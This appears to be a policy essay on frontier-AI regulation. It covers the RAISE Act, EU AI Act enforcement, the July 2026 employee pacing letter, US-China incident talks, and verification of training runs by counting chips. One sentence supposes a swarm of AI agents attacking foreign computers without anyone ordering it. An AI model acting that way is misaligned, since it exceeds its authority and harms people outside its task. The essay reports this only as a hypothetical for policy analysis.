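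New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53, and like that law it is now mainly about disclosure. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's usual one, but officials still learn of the danger only after the incident.

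The European Union has the strongest of these powers. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model's training will pass 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for such models. It can evaluate a model, demand changes, restrict its availability in the European market, or have it withdrawn or recalled, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But developers don't need approval before release, so the Commission would normally act after a model was on sale.

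The act largely excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission therefore couldn't use it to stop a training run in California, or to keep a company there from using an unreleased model to build the next one. A developer might still delay a release everywhere rather than launch in Europe and then have to withdraw.

No law in the table now gives officials a clear power to delay a training run or internal use, the two points where a delay slows capability most. Congress could pass a law that does, and the Democratic majority elected in November may make that more likely. But Trump can veto it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which would require many Republican votes.

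### The July letter and talks between governments

In a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", AI company employees asked for the ability to slow down but did not call for a slowdown. The letter, reproduced in Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that automated research could accelerate AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. It asks the US government to support work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would require, but doesn't specify the tools or say when governments should use them.

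This caution helped the letter attract signatures from Amodei and Pachocki and endorsements from their companies. An early count found 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff. Senior people signed at higher rates. The letter is good evidence that many people close to the work are worried, but it doesn't show what the other employees think. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that its wording played down the danger. Stronger wording would probably have put off some signatories, especially those who wanted preparations but no slowdown yet.

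In September the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither country agreed to delay a model, but the channel could matter in an emergency. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese computers, for example, officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack.

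Some supporters of the July letter think coordination could begin with just the United States and China. A wider group could then write common tests or help smaller countries carry them out. Britain could promote such work through its presidency of the G20, which began in December 2026. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China.

### What inspectors could check abroad

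In his September plan, Amodei treated coordination with authoritarian governments as the final step and warned that compliance would be hard to verify. Evaluators embedded in a company can check whether it is observing a waiting period by reading its task logs. But China is unlikely to let Americans do this inside its leading companies, and the United States is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic.

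Chips are easier to count than research tasks. If a country declares a million advanced chips and inspectors can confirm the total to within 5%, it could hide 50,000. Suppose training the next generation would normally take 200,000 chips three months. The hidden chips would take a year. Inspectors couldn't rule out a secret training run, but they could make it take four times as long. If each hidden chip needed 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, together they would use about 75 megawatts, which inspectors could look for in satellite images and electricity records.

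Better training methods would make counting chips a weaker check, because a developer could train the same model with fewer of them. Inspectors also can't tell from a chip count whether agents are using existing models to improve the next one's design. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability to limits on computing power, and he has good reasons in the case of a national law. A treaty might have to rely more on computing power, because foreign inspectors could check that cruder limit without reading anyone's code.

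Governments can already test some models developed in other countries. Anyone can download Chinese models with published weights, and Britain's AISI has tested several. Such tests would reveal that a released model had crossed an agreed threshold, but they would miss a more capable model that its developer kept private.

### Slow regulators, protected incumbents and other countries

Even a well-designed law may arrive late. At Anthropic's recent rate of one new Opus model every 60 days, a developer would release nine models between the New York legislature's vote on the RAISE Act and the day the law takes effect. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests that governments build the ability to regulate now but avoid heavy rules until they clearly need them. A law could follow this approach by creating the agency, having it hire testers, and letting it change thresholds without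 another vote in Congress. The agency would still have to recognize in time that heavier rules were needed, and officials who have never blocked a model may hesitate to block the first one.

A powerful agency could also come to serve the companies it regulates. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, the founder who asked who would control the officials, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Two of Amodei's less noticed proposals would help. He wants states to remain free to pass stronger safety laws, so a weak federal agency would not be the only regulator. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with the law. A company could then still face an expensive lawsuit over an approved model, so it would gain less from winning over the agency.

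Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the largest developers of shaping the rules to suit themselves. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a new frontier company with $1 billion in sales, but only about 0.03% for Anthropic at its recent rate of sales. Congress could reduce the difference by funding tests with a fee based on revenue. A waiting period may even favour challengers, since it applies after a large advance in capability and a company that is only catching up might not trigger it.

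Other countries may refuse to slow down. Amodei proposes pairing domestic rules with tighter controls on chips and better protection of model weights. According to The National, he supports the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which would strengthen controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. New American rules on remote access to chips have already led Nvidia to suspend shipments to South-East Asia, Diario TI reported. Such controls could preserve enough of a lead for American companies to wait a few months. They could also make China less willing to accept inspections, because it would be letting foreigners count chips that the United States was trying to stop it from buying.
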